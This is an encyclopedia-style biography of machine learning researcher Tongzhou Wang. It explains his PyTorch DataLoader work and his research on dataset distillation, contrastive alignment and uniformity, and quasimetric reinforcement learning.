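# Tongzhou Wang: PyTorch developer, MIT doctoral researcher and co-author of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

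## Berkeley and PyTorch, 2013–2020

Tongzhou Wang is a machine learning researcher who helped develop PyTorch, an open-source software library for building and training neural networks, and later earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His name appears in PyTorch's code and lists of maintainers. He also co-wrote the 2024 paper that proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that capable AI models are converging on a shared representation of the world behind their data. A copy of his home page archived in August 2025 lists OpenAI as his employer.

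A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, then applies a simple non-linear rule to the result. To set the weights, a training program runs the network on a small batch of examples, computes a loss (one number that measures how wrong the outputs are) and works out the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss: new weights = old weights − step size × gradient. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. Between input and output, the network turns each input into a list of numbers, or vector, called its representation. A good representation gives similar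 vectors to related inputs, such as two photographs of the same dog, even when their pixels have little in common.

### Berkeley

Wang studied at the University of California, Berkeley from August 2013 to May 2017 and earned a B.A. in computer science and statistics. The dates come from his résumé of 16 November 2017, and most of the details below about his undergraduate projects also come from him. He worked with professors Ren Ng, Stuart Russell and Alexei Efros.

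The project with Ng concerned light fields, which record the direction of each ray of light entering a camera. An ordinary photograph loses this information because each pixel adds up light that came through different parts of the lens. A light field has four dimensions because it takes four numbers to identify a ray, two for where it crosses the lens and two for where it lands on the image. Software that has all the rays can refocus a picture or shift its viewpoint after the exposure. In *Learning to Synthesize a 4D RGBD Light Field from a Single Image*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2017, Pratul Srinivasan, Wang, Ashwin Sreelal, Ravi Ramamoorthi and Ng trained a system to predict the missing rays from one photograph. For every ray, the system outputs a colour and a depth (the "D" in RGBD). Depth is hard to learn without measured depths as training labels, so the group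 relied on geometry instead, requiring the predicted depths of rays that should meet at one point in the scene to agree on where that point is. According to Wang, this constraint improved depth estimates from single images, and the dataset the group introduced for training was the largest public collection of light fields.

With Russell, Yi Wu and David Moore he worked on Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods for drawing conclusions from a probabilistic model. Such a model describes how hidden quantities could have produced some observed data, and the task is to reason back from the data to the hidden quantities. Exact answers are usually out of reach. An MCMC algorithm takes a long random walk among the possible values, arranged so that in the long run it visits each value in proportion to its probability. In the standard version, the algorithm stands at a state x, proposes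 a move to x′, and accepts the move with probability

min(1, [p(x′) q(x | x′)] / [p(x) q(x′ | x)]),

where p is the distribution it wants to sample from and q is the rule that generates proposals. With a poor q, the walk stays put or creeps. Gibbs sampling gets round this by redrawing one variable at a time from its exact distribution given all the others, and block Gibbs sampling redraws several together. Blocks help when variables depend closely on one another, but the exact distribution for a block is often too expensive to compute.

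Wang and his co-authors trained neural networks to approximate these block distributions and used the networks as q. The acceptance step corrects for the network's errors, so a mediocre network slows the walk down, but the walk still settles on the right distribution as long as the network gives every necessary move some chance. More ambitiously, the group wanted to reuse the trained networks. Models of different problems often contain the same small patterns of linked variables, and Wang reported that a proposal trained on one pattern also worked, without further training, elsewhere in the same model and in models it had not been trained on. The group imagined a library of these pretrained proposals. They first called the work "Neural Block Sampling" and gave a talk on it at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2017. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, another machine learning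 conference, in 2018 as *Meta-Learning MCMC Proposals*.

Efros's group had helped to create CycleGAN, a method for turning images of one kind into images of another, such as horses into zebras, without matched pairs to learn from. CycleGAN trains one network, G, to convert the first kind into the second, and another, F, to do the reverse. Two more networks, the discriminators, learn to tell real images from generated ones, which pushes G and F towards realistic output. G could still turn every horse into the same realistic zebra, so CycleGAN adds a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises pixel-by-pixel differences between an image x and its round trip F(G(x)). This loss can be too strict, because a zebra turned into a horse should lose its stripes, yet a perfect round trip requires rebuilding each stripe exactly, which is possible only if some trace of the stripes survives in the horse image.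 In a project for a graduate computer vision course, Wang and Yihan Lin made three changes to the loss to reduce artifacts in the generated images. A bibliography on the publication index CSAuthors, *Tongzhou Wang*, lists the work, "CycleGAN with Better Cycles", as a 2024 preprint, about seven years after the course. Wang also tried longer cycles through more than two sets of images, where matched pairs existed for some of the sets but not for others. Wang continued to work with Efros, and the two wrote a paper on dataset distillation with Antonio Torralba, one of Wang's doctoral advisers at MIT.

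While a student, Wang interned at Facebook in the summer of 2015 and at Airbnb in the summer of 2016. In 2015 he also co-founded Grue, an app that let students find and sign up for events.

### Work on PyTorch

In August 2017 Wang joined Facebook AI Research, the laboratory where PyTorch began, as a framework engineer in New York. PyTorch has two main components for training neural networks. One does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, called tensors, on an ordinary processor (CPU) or a graphics processor (GPU). The other, autograd, records each operation as the program runs, then works back through the record to find the gradient of the loss for every weight. Because PyTorch makes a new record on every run, a programmer can use ordinary loops and conditions, and the network's structure can change from one example to the next.

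On a page headed *Selected Open Source Projects*, Wang describes himself as a core developer of PyTorch from 2017 to 2020, in a team of fewer than ten. His listed work includes data loading, CPU and GPU kernels (the low-level routines that perform individual operations on each type of chip), programming interface design and autograd optimisation.

Elsewhere he gives a shorter span, from version 0.2 to version 1.2. PyTorch dates the GitHub release of version 0.2.0 to 28 August 2017, although the Thai technology site Blognone reported an announcement on 6 August. Packt Hub (2019) reported the release of version 1.2 on 8 August 2019. The versions put his time on the core team at about two years, while the calendar dates extend it into a fourth calendar year. Both can be right, because a developer can keep reviewing and fixing code after the last release he counts as his own. Either way, some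 of the work came after he left Facebook for MIT in 2018.

PyTorch 0.2 added training across several machines and gradients of gradients. Version 1.0, released in December 2018, added a compiler that let models run without Python. Version 1.2 contained more than 1,900 commits, which are individual sets of code changes.

Wang appears in the PyTorch project under other names. His résumé gives his GitHub user name as SsnL, and PyTorch's list of maintainers gives the owner of that account as "Simon Wang". The account's profile displays PyTorch beside the code for five research projects, including dataset distillation and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The PyTorch component most closely tied to the name Simon Wang is the DataLoader.

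### How the DataLoader works

A GPU can often process a batch of images faster than a single program can read them from disk, decode and crop them. If one process does everything, the GPU sits idle between batches. The DataLoader moves the preparation into other processes, so that the next batches are ready when the model needs them. It uses separate processes because the Global Interpreter Lock, a feature of standard Python, stops threads within one process from running Python code in parallel. The official documentation, PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* (2025), and the commented code, PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.dataloader*, explain the mechanics.

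The user supplies a dataset, most commonly an object that returns one example for each index. For example, `dataset[7]` might read the eighth image in a folder together with its label. A sampler then puts the indices in ascending order or shuffles them afresh for each pass through the data. A second sampler groups the indices into lists of the chosen batch size. Ten examples and a batch size of four give two lists of four indices and one of two, and the user can have the DataLoader drop the short list.

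All this happens in the main process, which sends lists of indices to worker processes. Each worker has its own index queue, and the main process adds lists to the queues in rotation. By default, it first sends two lists per worker, so four workers start with eight batches to prepare. A worker takes a list from its queue, fetches the examples and collates them, stacking the separate items into tensors with one extra dimension for the batch. If every example is an image with a class label, the result is one tensor of images and one of labels.

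The workers put finished batches into a shared result queue. Batches may finish out of order because some may contain larger files than others, so each carries a serial number and the main process holds back any that arrive early. If the batches are going to a GPU, a thread in the main process can first copy them into pinned memory, which the operating system may not move or write out to disk. This makes the transfer to the GPU much faster. The training program takes its next batch from a final queue.

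Splitting the work among processes can cause random numbers to repeat. On Unix systems a new worker starts as a copy of its parent, so in early versions of PyTorch every worker inherited the same state of the random number generator. Workers that made random crops or flips all made the same ones. The notes to version 0.3.1, released in February 2018, describe a fix in which the main process draws a base seed and each worker adds its own number to it. The same release gave users a time limit for loading a batch and clearer errors when a worker crashed. Wang was on the team by then, but the notes do not credit individuals. The fix covers only PyTorch's own generator. Other libraries' generators may still produce the same numbers in every worker, but users can seed them in a function that PyTorch runs when each worker starts.

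Memory is another problem. A copied process at first shares its parent's memory, and the system duplicates a portion only when one of the processes writes to it. But Python stores a reference count inside each object and updates it even when a program only reads the object, so a worker that reads through a long Python list of file names ends up with its own copy of the list. With enough workers, these copies can exhaust a machine's memory. PyTorch recommends keeping such lists in formats that don't store a count for each item, such as NumPy arrays.

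Shutting down the processes is difficult because one that waits for data from a dead process can wait forever. A long comment in the PyTorch source covers the possible cases: the data run out, the main program ends or fails, or the operating system kills one of the processes. In one case, a program uses a DataLoader inside a subprocess and hits an error. The error report keeps the DataLoader's iterator alive, so its clean-up code never runs and the workers never receive the signal to stop. Python's exit routine then waits for them, and the program hangs. The developers therefore marked the workers as daemons, which Python terminates without waiting. In a remark in the code signed with his user name, "@ssnl", Wang wrote that he could not see why Python calls the exit routine at that point, since it is already registered to run at exit. He had traced the code back to 2008 and found no explanation.

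The design so far assumes a map-style dataset, PyTorch's term for one whose examples can each be fetched by index. For data that arrive as a stream, such as records from a remote server or logs written during training, PyTorch has iterable-style datasets, which only supply the next item. These have no indices for a sampler to shuffle or for the main process to divide among the workers. Each worker instead receives a copy of the whole dataset object and reads from the beginning, so two workers reading the same ten-item stream deliver every item twice unless the user splits the stream between them.

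To make the split, the dataset's code calls `get_worker_info`, which returns the worker's number and the total number of workers. Worker 0 can then take the first five items and worker 1 the other five. PyTorch does not check that the user has done this, and even a correct split has side effects. If the batch size is three and the user has chosen to drop incomplete batches, a single process makes three batches from the ten items and discards one item. Two workers with five items each make one batch and discard two items each, so four of the ten items are lost and the program gets two batches instead of the three the DataLoader had estimated. PyTorch's documentation includes warnings about both effects, but the user is responsible for handling them.

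PyTorch's *Add IterableDataset (#19228)* introduced iterable-style datasets and `get_worker_info`, and split the DataLoader's internal code into single-process and multi-process parts. The new features were released in version 1.2, according to a feature request for another library, reposted as Lightrun's *Support for IterableDatasets*. Version 1.2 is the last in the span Wang gives for his own work. The description of the change lists a reviewer but no author, so it does not by itself establish whether Wang wrote the change.

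### Maintainer status and other software

PyTorch assigns each part of the library to maintainers, who fix urgent problems, review and merge proposed changes, answer questions and keep the documentation up to date. An undated copy of the maintainer list, titled *persons of interest*, has two active maintainers for multiprocessing and DataLoaders, Vitaly Fedyunin and Simon Wang. By version 2.4, released in 2024, PyTorch had moved Fedyunin to emeritus status, and Wang was the only active maintainer for that area. He therefore held the post four years after the end date he gives for his time as a core developer, though the list doesn't show how much work he did in it.

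He has since become emeritus too. The documentation for versions 2.12 and 2.13, both from 2026, shows the change. PyTorch listed Simon Wang as emeritus on a page updated on 14 April that year, and PyTorch (2026) still did so in its list of 5 June, where Alban Desmaison is the only active maintainer under the heading "Multiprocessing".

Two smaller projects from these years came more from Wang's research than from his job. Since 2018, by his account in *Selected Open Source Projects*, he has helped to maintain the PyTorch version of CycleGAN and pix2pix, a related method that learns from matched pairs of images. In 2019 and 2020 he developed torchreparam, which he describes as one of the earliest PyTorch toolkits for re-parametrising neural networks. Normally each layer of a network stores its own weights, and training adjusts them directly. In a re-parametrised network, another calculation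 produces the weights, and training adjusts the values used in that calculation. For instance, a second network might output the weights of the first. The technique is useful in meta-learning, where researchers train the learning process itself and need gradients to pass through the weights to whatever produced them.

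## Images and contrastive learning at MIT, 2018–2021

Wang moved to MIT in 2018 for a doctorate at the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), advised by Antonio Torralba and Phillip Isola. One of his papers from that November lists both Facebook AI Research and CSAIL as his affiliations. Torralba works on computer vision, including the biases of image datasets and what the parts of a trained network respond to. Isola works on image generation and representation learning, and was the lead author of pix2pix. Both are professors in MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, according to the author notes for their textbook, *Foundations of Computer Vision*. A graduate fellowship from the same department supported Wang's research in 2020. He also helped develop an MIT course, 6.S898 Deep Learning, and mentored students in a programme he abbreviates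 as SGI.

### Dataset distillation

In *Dataset Distillation* (2018), Wang, Jun-Yan Zhu, Torralba and Efros looked for a handful of synthetic images that could train a network almost as well as a full dataset of thousands. Ordinary training adjusts only the network's weights, but they adjusted the images as well. The images did not have to look like anything in the original data.

The method starts with a network whose weights are θ₀ and takes one training step on the synthetic images x̃:

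θ₁ = θ₀ − η ∇ℓ(x̃, θ₀),

where ℓ is the average loss, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the weights and η is the step size. The new weights θ₁ depend on every pixel of the synthetic images. The program now runs the network with these weights on a batch of real images x and computes the loss ℓ(x, θ₁). If the loss is high, the synthetic images were poor training data. Automatic differentiation traces the loss back through the training step to the pixels, and the program changes each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It adjusts η in the same way but leaves the labels alone, so the image labelled "3" keeps that label however strange it becomes. The program repeats the cycle with new batches of real images. When training takes several steps, the gradient has to pass back through all of them. This requires gradients of gradients and a lot of memory.

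On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the group reduced 60,000 training images to ten, one per digit. Training on those ten raised a network's accuracy from 12.90% to 93.76%, compared with about 99% for training on the full dataset. The result holds only for a network that starts from the same initial weights used to make the images. Such images often look like noise because they encode the starting weights along with the digits.

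The group also optimised images to work across many random initialisations. These images showed recognisable features of each class, but accuracy was much lower. With 100 images, randomly initialised networks averaged 79.5% on MNIST, and results varied widely between networks. Training on simple averages of the real digits gave 77.1%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using 100 cluster centres of real digits reached 92.2%. Distillation had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With 100 synthetic images, accuracy was 54.0% with a fixed initialisation and 36.8% with random ones, compared with 29.4% for the best of the simple alternatives and about 80% for the full dataset.

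A calculation for a linear model helps explain why random initialisation is so much harder. If the M synthetic inputs are the rows of a matrix d̃, one training step multiplies the starting weights by I − (η/M)d̃ᵀd̃ and adds a term that does not depend on them. To reach the best weights from any starting point, the result cannot depend on the starting weights, so the matrix multiplying them must be zero. This is possible only if M is at least the number of input dimensions, which is 784 for MNIST images. Real networks are not linear and can be trained for more than one step, and in the experiments several steps worked much better than one with the same number of images.

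The method worked better on networks that had already been trained. Using one synthetic image per category, the group adapted a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to another dataset, PASCAL-VOC. The network reached 70.75% accuracy, compared with 75.57% after training on all of the new data. The group also created a few malicious images that make an accurate classifier misclassify one category as another after a single training step.

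George Cazenavette led two later papers with the same four researchers. In *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022) first trained many networks on the real data and saved the weights after every pass through it. A new network then started from one of these saved points and took a few steps on the synthetic images, so gradients no longer had to pass through a whole training run. The loss was the squared distance between the new network's weights and those the original network had reached at a later saved point, divided by the squared distance between the original's two saved points. With 10 images per class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 65.3%, compared with 36.8% for the 2018 method, although the two results come from different network designs. With 50 images per class, accuracy was about 71.5%. The group also distilled images at 128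 × 128 pixels, where earlier work had mostly used 32 × 32.

Images distilled with one network design often worked poorly for training another. *Generalizing Dataset Distillation via Deep Generative Prior* (2023) addressed this with a pretrained generator that turns vectors into images. The method adjusts the vectors rather than adjusting the pixels directly. The resulting images worked better across designs and had less of the fine-grained noise common in earlier distilled images.

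By 2026 researchers were working at the scale of ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and more than a million images. *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss* (2026) reports distilling it in 80 minutes, and identifies lost information as the main weakness of the leading methods. *Accelerating Large-Scale Dataset Distillation via Exploration-Exploitation Optimization* (2026) aims to speed up distillation, and *Soft Label Pruning and Quantization for Large-Scale Dataset Distillation* (2026) aims to shrink the soft labels, the lists of class probabilities that many methods store with their images. Wang helps maintain *Awesome Dataset Distillation* (Li, Zhao and Wang, 2022), a catalogue of the field that credits the 2018 paper with introducing the task and notes that more papers have appeared each year since 2022.

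### Alignment and uniformity

Unlike dataset distillation as Wang first proposed it, which needs a label for every image, contrastive learning uses no labels. A program makes two altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping it in different places and shifting its colours. The copies form a positive pair, and randomly chosen other images serve as negatives. Training adjusts an encoder, the network that turns images into vectors, so that the vectors of a positive pair move together and those of the negatives move away. To test the vectors, researchers usually freeze the encoder and train a simple classifier on its output with labels.

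By 2020 the method worked well, but the usual explanation for its success had a problem. Many researchers read the contrastive loss as an estimate of how much information the two copies share. Yet better estimates of that quantity sometimes produced worse representations. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, explained the loss by where it puts the vectors. Contrastive methods commonly scale every vector to length 1, which places it on a hypersphere: a circle in two dimensions, an ordinary sphere in three, and a surface that nobody can picture in the 128 dimensions of most of their experiments. They defined two measures of an encoder f, both better when lower:

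- Alignment loss = mean of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α over positive pairs (x, y)
- Uniformity loss = log of the mean of exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over random pairs (x, y)

Here α and t are positive numbers, often both 2. The alignment loss is zero when the two copies of every image have the same vector. An encoder could achieve this by giving all images the same vector, but those vectors would be useless. The uniformity loss rules that out because it falls as the vectors spread over the sphere.

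For example, with four points on a circle and t = 2, the loss is the logarithm of the average of exp(−2d²) over the six pairs of points, where d is the distance between the points in a pair. If all four points coincide, every distance is 0, the average is 1 and the loss is 0. If they are evenly spaced, the four neighbouring pairs have d² = 2 and contribute exp(−4), about 0.0183 each. The two opposite pairs have d² = 4 and contribute exp(−8), about 0.0003 each. The average is about 0.0123 and its logarithm is about −4.40.

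Because of the exponential, the uniformity loss can differ between arrangements with the same average squared distance. If two of the points sit together at the top of the circle and two at the bottom, that average is 16/6, exactly as for evenly spaced points, so a loss built on it would be the same for both arrangements. The uniformity loss is higher for the paired points, at about −1.10, because the two coinciding pairs contribute 1 each. Wang and Isola proved that the uniform distribution is the only one on the sphere that minimizes this loss.

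The usual contrastive loss has neither measure written into it. For a positive pair (x, y) and M negatives xᵢ, it is the average of

−log [ e^(f(x)·f(y)/τ) / ( e^(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + Σᵢ e^(f(xᵢ)·f(y)/τ) ) ],

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The logarithm of the numerator gives −f(x)·f(y)/τ. For vectors of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v, so a larger product means a smaller distance, and this part of the loss improves alignment. In the denominator, the positive pair supplies one term and the negatives supply M. As M grows, the positive pair's share shrinks towards nothing, and the sum divided by M approaches an average over the whole dataset. After subtracting log M, which has no effect on training, the loss approaches

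−(1/τ) × [mean of f(x)·f(y) over positive pairs] + [mean over x of log(mean over x′ of e^(f(x)·f(x′)/τ))].

The term before the plus sign is lowest under perfect alignment, and the term after it is lowest when the vectors are uniformly distributed, if the encoder can achieve that. This second term closely resembles the uniformity loss with t = 1/(2τ), except that it takes the logarithm before averaging over x instead of after. The bound on the error from using only M negatives shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so using a hundred times as many cuts it to a tenth. Some methods use 65,536 negatives.

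No encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity on a finite dataset. Perfect alignment puts all versions of an image at one point, and a finite number of points cannot cover a sphere evenly. In practice, training has to compromise between the two.

### Experiments and later findings

Wang and Isola trained 523 encoders on four datasets, varying the weights on the losses, the temperature, the batch size and other settings. They plotted each encoder's accuracy against the two measures. The best encoders generally had low values on both. The table compares the best encoders trained with only the contrastive loss to the best trained with only the two new losses.

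| Data | Encoders | Test | Contrastive loss | Alignment and uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, photographs | 306 | Classification | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| NYU-Depth-V2, indoor scenes | 64 | Depth error (lower is better) | 0.7024 | 0.7014 |
| ImageNet-100, photographs | 45 | Classification | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| BookCorpus, sentences | 108 | Film review sentiment | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| BookCorpus, sentences | Same 108 | Product review sentiment | 83.86% | 80.95% |

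The new losses did slightly better than the contrastive loss on images and clearly worse on text. On full ImageNet they scored 67.69%, against an average of 67.5% for the contrastive loss. The text system fitted the theory less closely because it used different encoders for the two sentences of a pair and did not scale its vectors to length 1 during training.

A correlation across hundreds of encoders could have come from a third factor, so Wang and Isola also took an encoder trained at a poorly chosen temperature and trained it further. Optimising only alignment or only uniformity improved that measure but damaged the other and lowered accuracy. Accuracy rose steadily when they optimised both. This is good evidence that the measures matter for ordinary image training, though it doesn't show that every encoder with good scores is useful.

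Later theory showed that an encoder can minimise the contrastive loss and still be of little use for classification. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) considers the case in which no altered copy of one image could also have come from another. If an encoder has the lowest possible loss, shuffling its vectors among the images, so that a cat might get a lorry's vector, leaves the loss unchanged because the set of vectors is the same. Yet some shuffles leave a simple classifier with almost no useful information. Qi Zhang, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, give a similar example with random vectors, in which alignment and uniformity are as good as possible but accuracy on K classes is close to 1/K, the rate for guessing.

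Something else must therefore bring images of the same class together. Zhang and his co-authors, developing a theory from *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022), argue that it is the cropping and recolouring. Close crops of two different cars may both show little more than a tyre. If the crops are nearly identical, the encoder gives them nearly the same vector, and alignment then draws the two cars together. A chain of such overlaps can connect a whole class. Under their assumptions, the classification loss exceeds the contrastive loss by at most 2Dε + 4√α + e/√M, where D measures how long the chains are, ε is the largest distance between the vectors of a positive pair, α is the chance that an alteration changes an image's class (unrelated to the α in the alignment loss), and M is again the number of negatives. Crops that are too aggressive can also make different classes overlap. Wang and Isola used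 standard alterations in their image experiments, which may be why their measures tracked accuracy so well.

Wang later co-wrote *Deep Augmentation* (Brüel-Gabrielsson et al., 2023), which reports a counterexample from practice. The team added dropout, which sets random values inside a network to zero, at selected layers during contrastive training. One of their image encoders matched the standard method, SimCLR, on alignment and uniformity but did worse at classification. They concluded that the two measures miss part of what makes a representation good, and preferred to compare the similarity between the network's layers.

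Fang, Li and colleagues showed in *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) that the uniformity loss also has flaws as a measure. Duplicating the data changes the score even though the distribution stays the same. Adding a second copy of each of the four evenly spaced points above, for example, raises the loss from −4.40 to about −1.87. The loss is also poor at detecting dimensional collapse, in which the vectors use only some of the available dimensions. Adding coordinates that are always zero doesn't change the distances or the score. In three dimensions, the loss is still lower when the points use the whole space. Four points at the corners of a regular tetrahedron score −5.33, against −4.40 for four around the equator. In hundreds of dimensions the difference nearly disappears, because random vectors are almost at right angles to each other whether they use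 all the dimensions or half of them. Fang and colleagues proposed a replacement based on the mean and covariance of the vectors, and improved several methods by adding it to their losses.

Later work has kept the two goals but replaced the original formulas. *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) trains an encoder to spread its vectors evenly over a hypersphere while keeping different views of an image close together. It enforces the even spread by projecting the vectors onto many directions and comparing each projection with the one a uniform distribution would give.

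### Generated images and noise

Wang wrote *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) with David Bau, Steven Liu, Zhu and Torralba. It describes how to edit the weights of a trained image generator so that a change carries over to the images it produces afterwards. He was also a co-author, with Isola and Torralba, of Baradad and Wulff's *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021), which tested whether an encoder could learn without photographs. The training images included piles of overlapping coloured shapes, random textures with the statistics of natural scenes, and the output of a generator with untrained weights. To compare the sources, the researchers trained small encoders with the alignment and uniformity losses. They then used another contrastive method to train a larger network on a mixture of four sources, and tested it on 100 classes of real photographs. Its accuracy was 60.66%,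 against 86.12% after training on ImageNet and 10.84% for an untrained network. Realistic structure and variety in the images both helped, but the most natural-looking source was not always the best.

Torralba and Isola returned to the question in November 2026 with *Shaping Useful Noise* (Choi, Torralba and colleagues, 2026), which used a statistical model of real photographs to estimate how probable each synthetic image was. Real photographs range widely, from simple, high-probability scenes to dense, low-probability textures. Across nine synthetic datasets, those that matched this range more closely produced better encoders, with a rank correlation of −0.87 between mismatch and ImageNet accuracy. Training on pure random noise, the worst match, gave 20.26% accuracy, while training on the best match, a set from a modern image generator, gave 29.17%.

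## Distances and world models for agents, 2022–2023

Wang's master's thesis at MIT, *Geometric Properties of Learned Representations* (2022), extended his work on images to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from the rewards or costs that follow. Isola and Torralba were again his advisers. The thesis covers two properties of a representation, distance (how far apart the vectors of different inputs are) and invariance (which changes to an input leave its vector unchanged). Wang began with contrastive learning, where alignment is a form of invariance, and then described two methods for agents. One learns a distance equal to the cost of the best plan, and the other learns vectors that leave out noise in the environment.

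### Agents, goals and costs

An agent is a program that chooses actions, such as the controller of a robot. At each step it is in some state, such as the position and speed of a car. It picks an action, moves to a new state and incurs a cost, which researchers usually write as a negative reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. If the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process (MDP).

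In a goal-reaching task, the agent must reach a chosen state g at the lowest possible cost. The optimal value function V*(s; g) gives the highest total reward it can expect on the way from s to g, so −V*(s; g) is the lowest expected cost. An agent that knows this function can choose the action with the lowest sum of immediate and remaining cost, without searching far ahead.

A quasimetric d gives every ordered pair of points a number, zero or greater, that obeys two rules:

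- d(x, x) = 0 for every x
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) for all x, y and z (the triangle inequality)

An ordinary distance, or metric, must also be the same in both directions. Driving times in a town with one-way streets are a quasimetric but not a metric.

The lowest cost of reaching a goal obeys both rules. It is zero when the agent is already at the goal. The lowest cost from x to z can't exceed the lowest cost from x to y plus the lowest cost from y to z, because the agent can always go through y. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) proved the converse in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, showing that every quasimetric is the optimal cost function of some MDP. Their construction gives the agent an action for each state that takes it directly there at a cost of d.

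The number of steps an imperfect policy takes between states need not form a quasimetric. Suppose an agent steps from A to B when its goal is B, and from B to C when its goal is C, but stands still at A when its goal is C. The step counts are 1, 1 and infinity, which breaks the triangle inequality.

### Networks that learn a quasimetric

The simplest way to learn distances with a neural network is to join the descriptions of two points into one input and train the network to output a number. Wang and Isola (2022), in *On the Learning and Learnability of Quasimetrics*, showed that such networks can fit known distances and still violate the triangle inequality. In a test with three points, they trained networks on eight of the nine ordered pairs and held out the distance from a to c. Given the other distances, the triangle inequality required it to lie between 28 and 31. Over 100 runs, the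 unconstrained networks matched the training distances closely but often predicted values far outside that range. Networks that placed the points in Euclidean space satisfied the triangle inequality but could not represent distances that differ by direction. Their mean squared error on the training pairs was 58.83, against 0.02 for the unconstrained networks.

This happens because an unconstrained network does not inherently link a point in the first position to the same point in the second. Wang and Isola's proof uses two training sets. Both contain the distances d(x, z) = 100 and d(w, z) = 1, and the task is to predict d(y, z).

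- If the training set also has d(x, y) = 1, then d(y, z) must be at least 99, because otherwise the route from x through y would be too short.
- If it has d(y, w) = 1 instead, then d(y, z) can be at most 2, through w.

The sets also contain pairs with two stand-in points, y′ and w′, so that swapping y with y′ and w with w′ in the second position turns one set into the other without changing the test pair (y, z). A learning method unaffected by such swaps must give the same answer in both cases and be badly wrong in at least one. The proof covers nearest-neighbour prediction, a standard form of linear regression and an idealised model of very wide networks. It uses data designed to make these methods fail, and Wang and Isola acknowledged that an average-case analysis would be a useful addition.

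Their alternative was the Poisson Quasimetric Embedding (PQE). An encoder turns each point into a grid of numbers, u for the start and v for the destination, and a fixed type of formula gives the distance:

d(u, v) = Σᵢ αᵢ (1 − exp(−Σⱼ max(uᵢⱼ − vᵢⱼ, 0))),

where the weights αᵢ are not negative. Only coordinates in which u exceeds v count, so the distance can change when u and v trade places. The formula obeys the triangle inequality whatever the encoder does. Wang and Isola also proved that, for any n points with finite distances, some encoder has distortion of order t log² n. Distortion multiplies the worst overestimate by the worst underestimate, so doubling one distance and halving another gives 4. The number t, called treewidth, measures how far the underlying network of routes is from a simple tree. The guarantee is that a good encoder exists, and training may not find it.

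PQE had mixed results against unconstrained networks on a graph of 685,230 web pages and their links. Its average error on finite distances was 1.63 clicks, against 2.12 for the best unconstrained network. But an unconstrained network with a penalty for breaking the triangle inequality did slightly better than PQE on squared error for discounted distances, which gives little weight to differences between very long paths.

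Each term of the PQE formula also levels off as the vectors move apart, so its gradient fades and training slows. Wang and Isola removed this problem in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (2022), a NeurIPS workshop paper. An Interval Quasimetric Embedding (IQE) draws an interval from uⱼ to vⱼ wherever vⱼ is larger, and measures the total length the intervals cover. If u = (0, 1, 5) and v = (2, 4, 4), the intervals are 0 to 2 and 1 to 4. Together they cover 0 to 4, so the distance from u to v is 4. From v to u, the only interval is 4 to 5, so the distance is 1. The full model computes several such lengths and either adds them or mixes their maximum and mean.

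Doubling both vectors doubles the distance, and the formula itself needs at most one trainable parameter. The version that uses the maximum can represent any finite set of quasimetric distances exactly, a stronger guarantee than PQE's. On the web graph, the version that adds the lengths had a squared error 61% below the best earlier result. Wang and Isola also corrected their previous paper's claim that two older designs, Deep Norm and Wide Norm, could represent only some quasimetrics. They proved that both can approximate all of them. Wang's PyTorch package *torchqmet* implements IQE, PQE, Deep Norm, Wide Norm and the Metric Residual Network.

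### Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning

A researcher could put one of these models into an existing algorithm such as Q-learning, which repeatedly updates its estimate of the cost from a state using its estimate for the next state. But the intermediate estimates may not be quasimetrics, and then the model can't represent them. Wang, Torralba, Isola and Amy Zhang, who was at the University of Texas at Austin and Meta AI, designed a new objective instead. Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning (QRL) trains an IQE to

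maximise the mean of d(s, g) over random starts s and goals g,
subject to d(s, s′) ≤ c for every observed step from s to s′ at cost c.

For example, suppose an agent in a one-way loop can go only from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and each step counts as a distance of 1. The constraints hold d(A, B), d(B, C) and d(C, A) to at most 1. Training pushes A and C apart, but by the triangle inequality d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C) ≤ 2. The learned distance therefore stops rising at 2 from A to C and at 1 from C to A, which is the number of steps each trip takes.

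The same argument works for any number of states. Every route from s to g sets an upper limit on d(s, g), and the shortest route sets the lowest limit. All the learned distances can reach their limits together because the true distances form a quasimetric that meets every constraint. Without the push to make distances larger, a distance of zero everywhere would also meet the constraints. With a symmetric distance, the limit of 1 from C to A would also apply from A to C, which is half the true distance.

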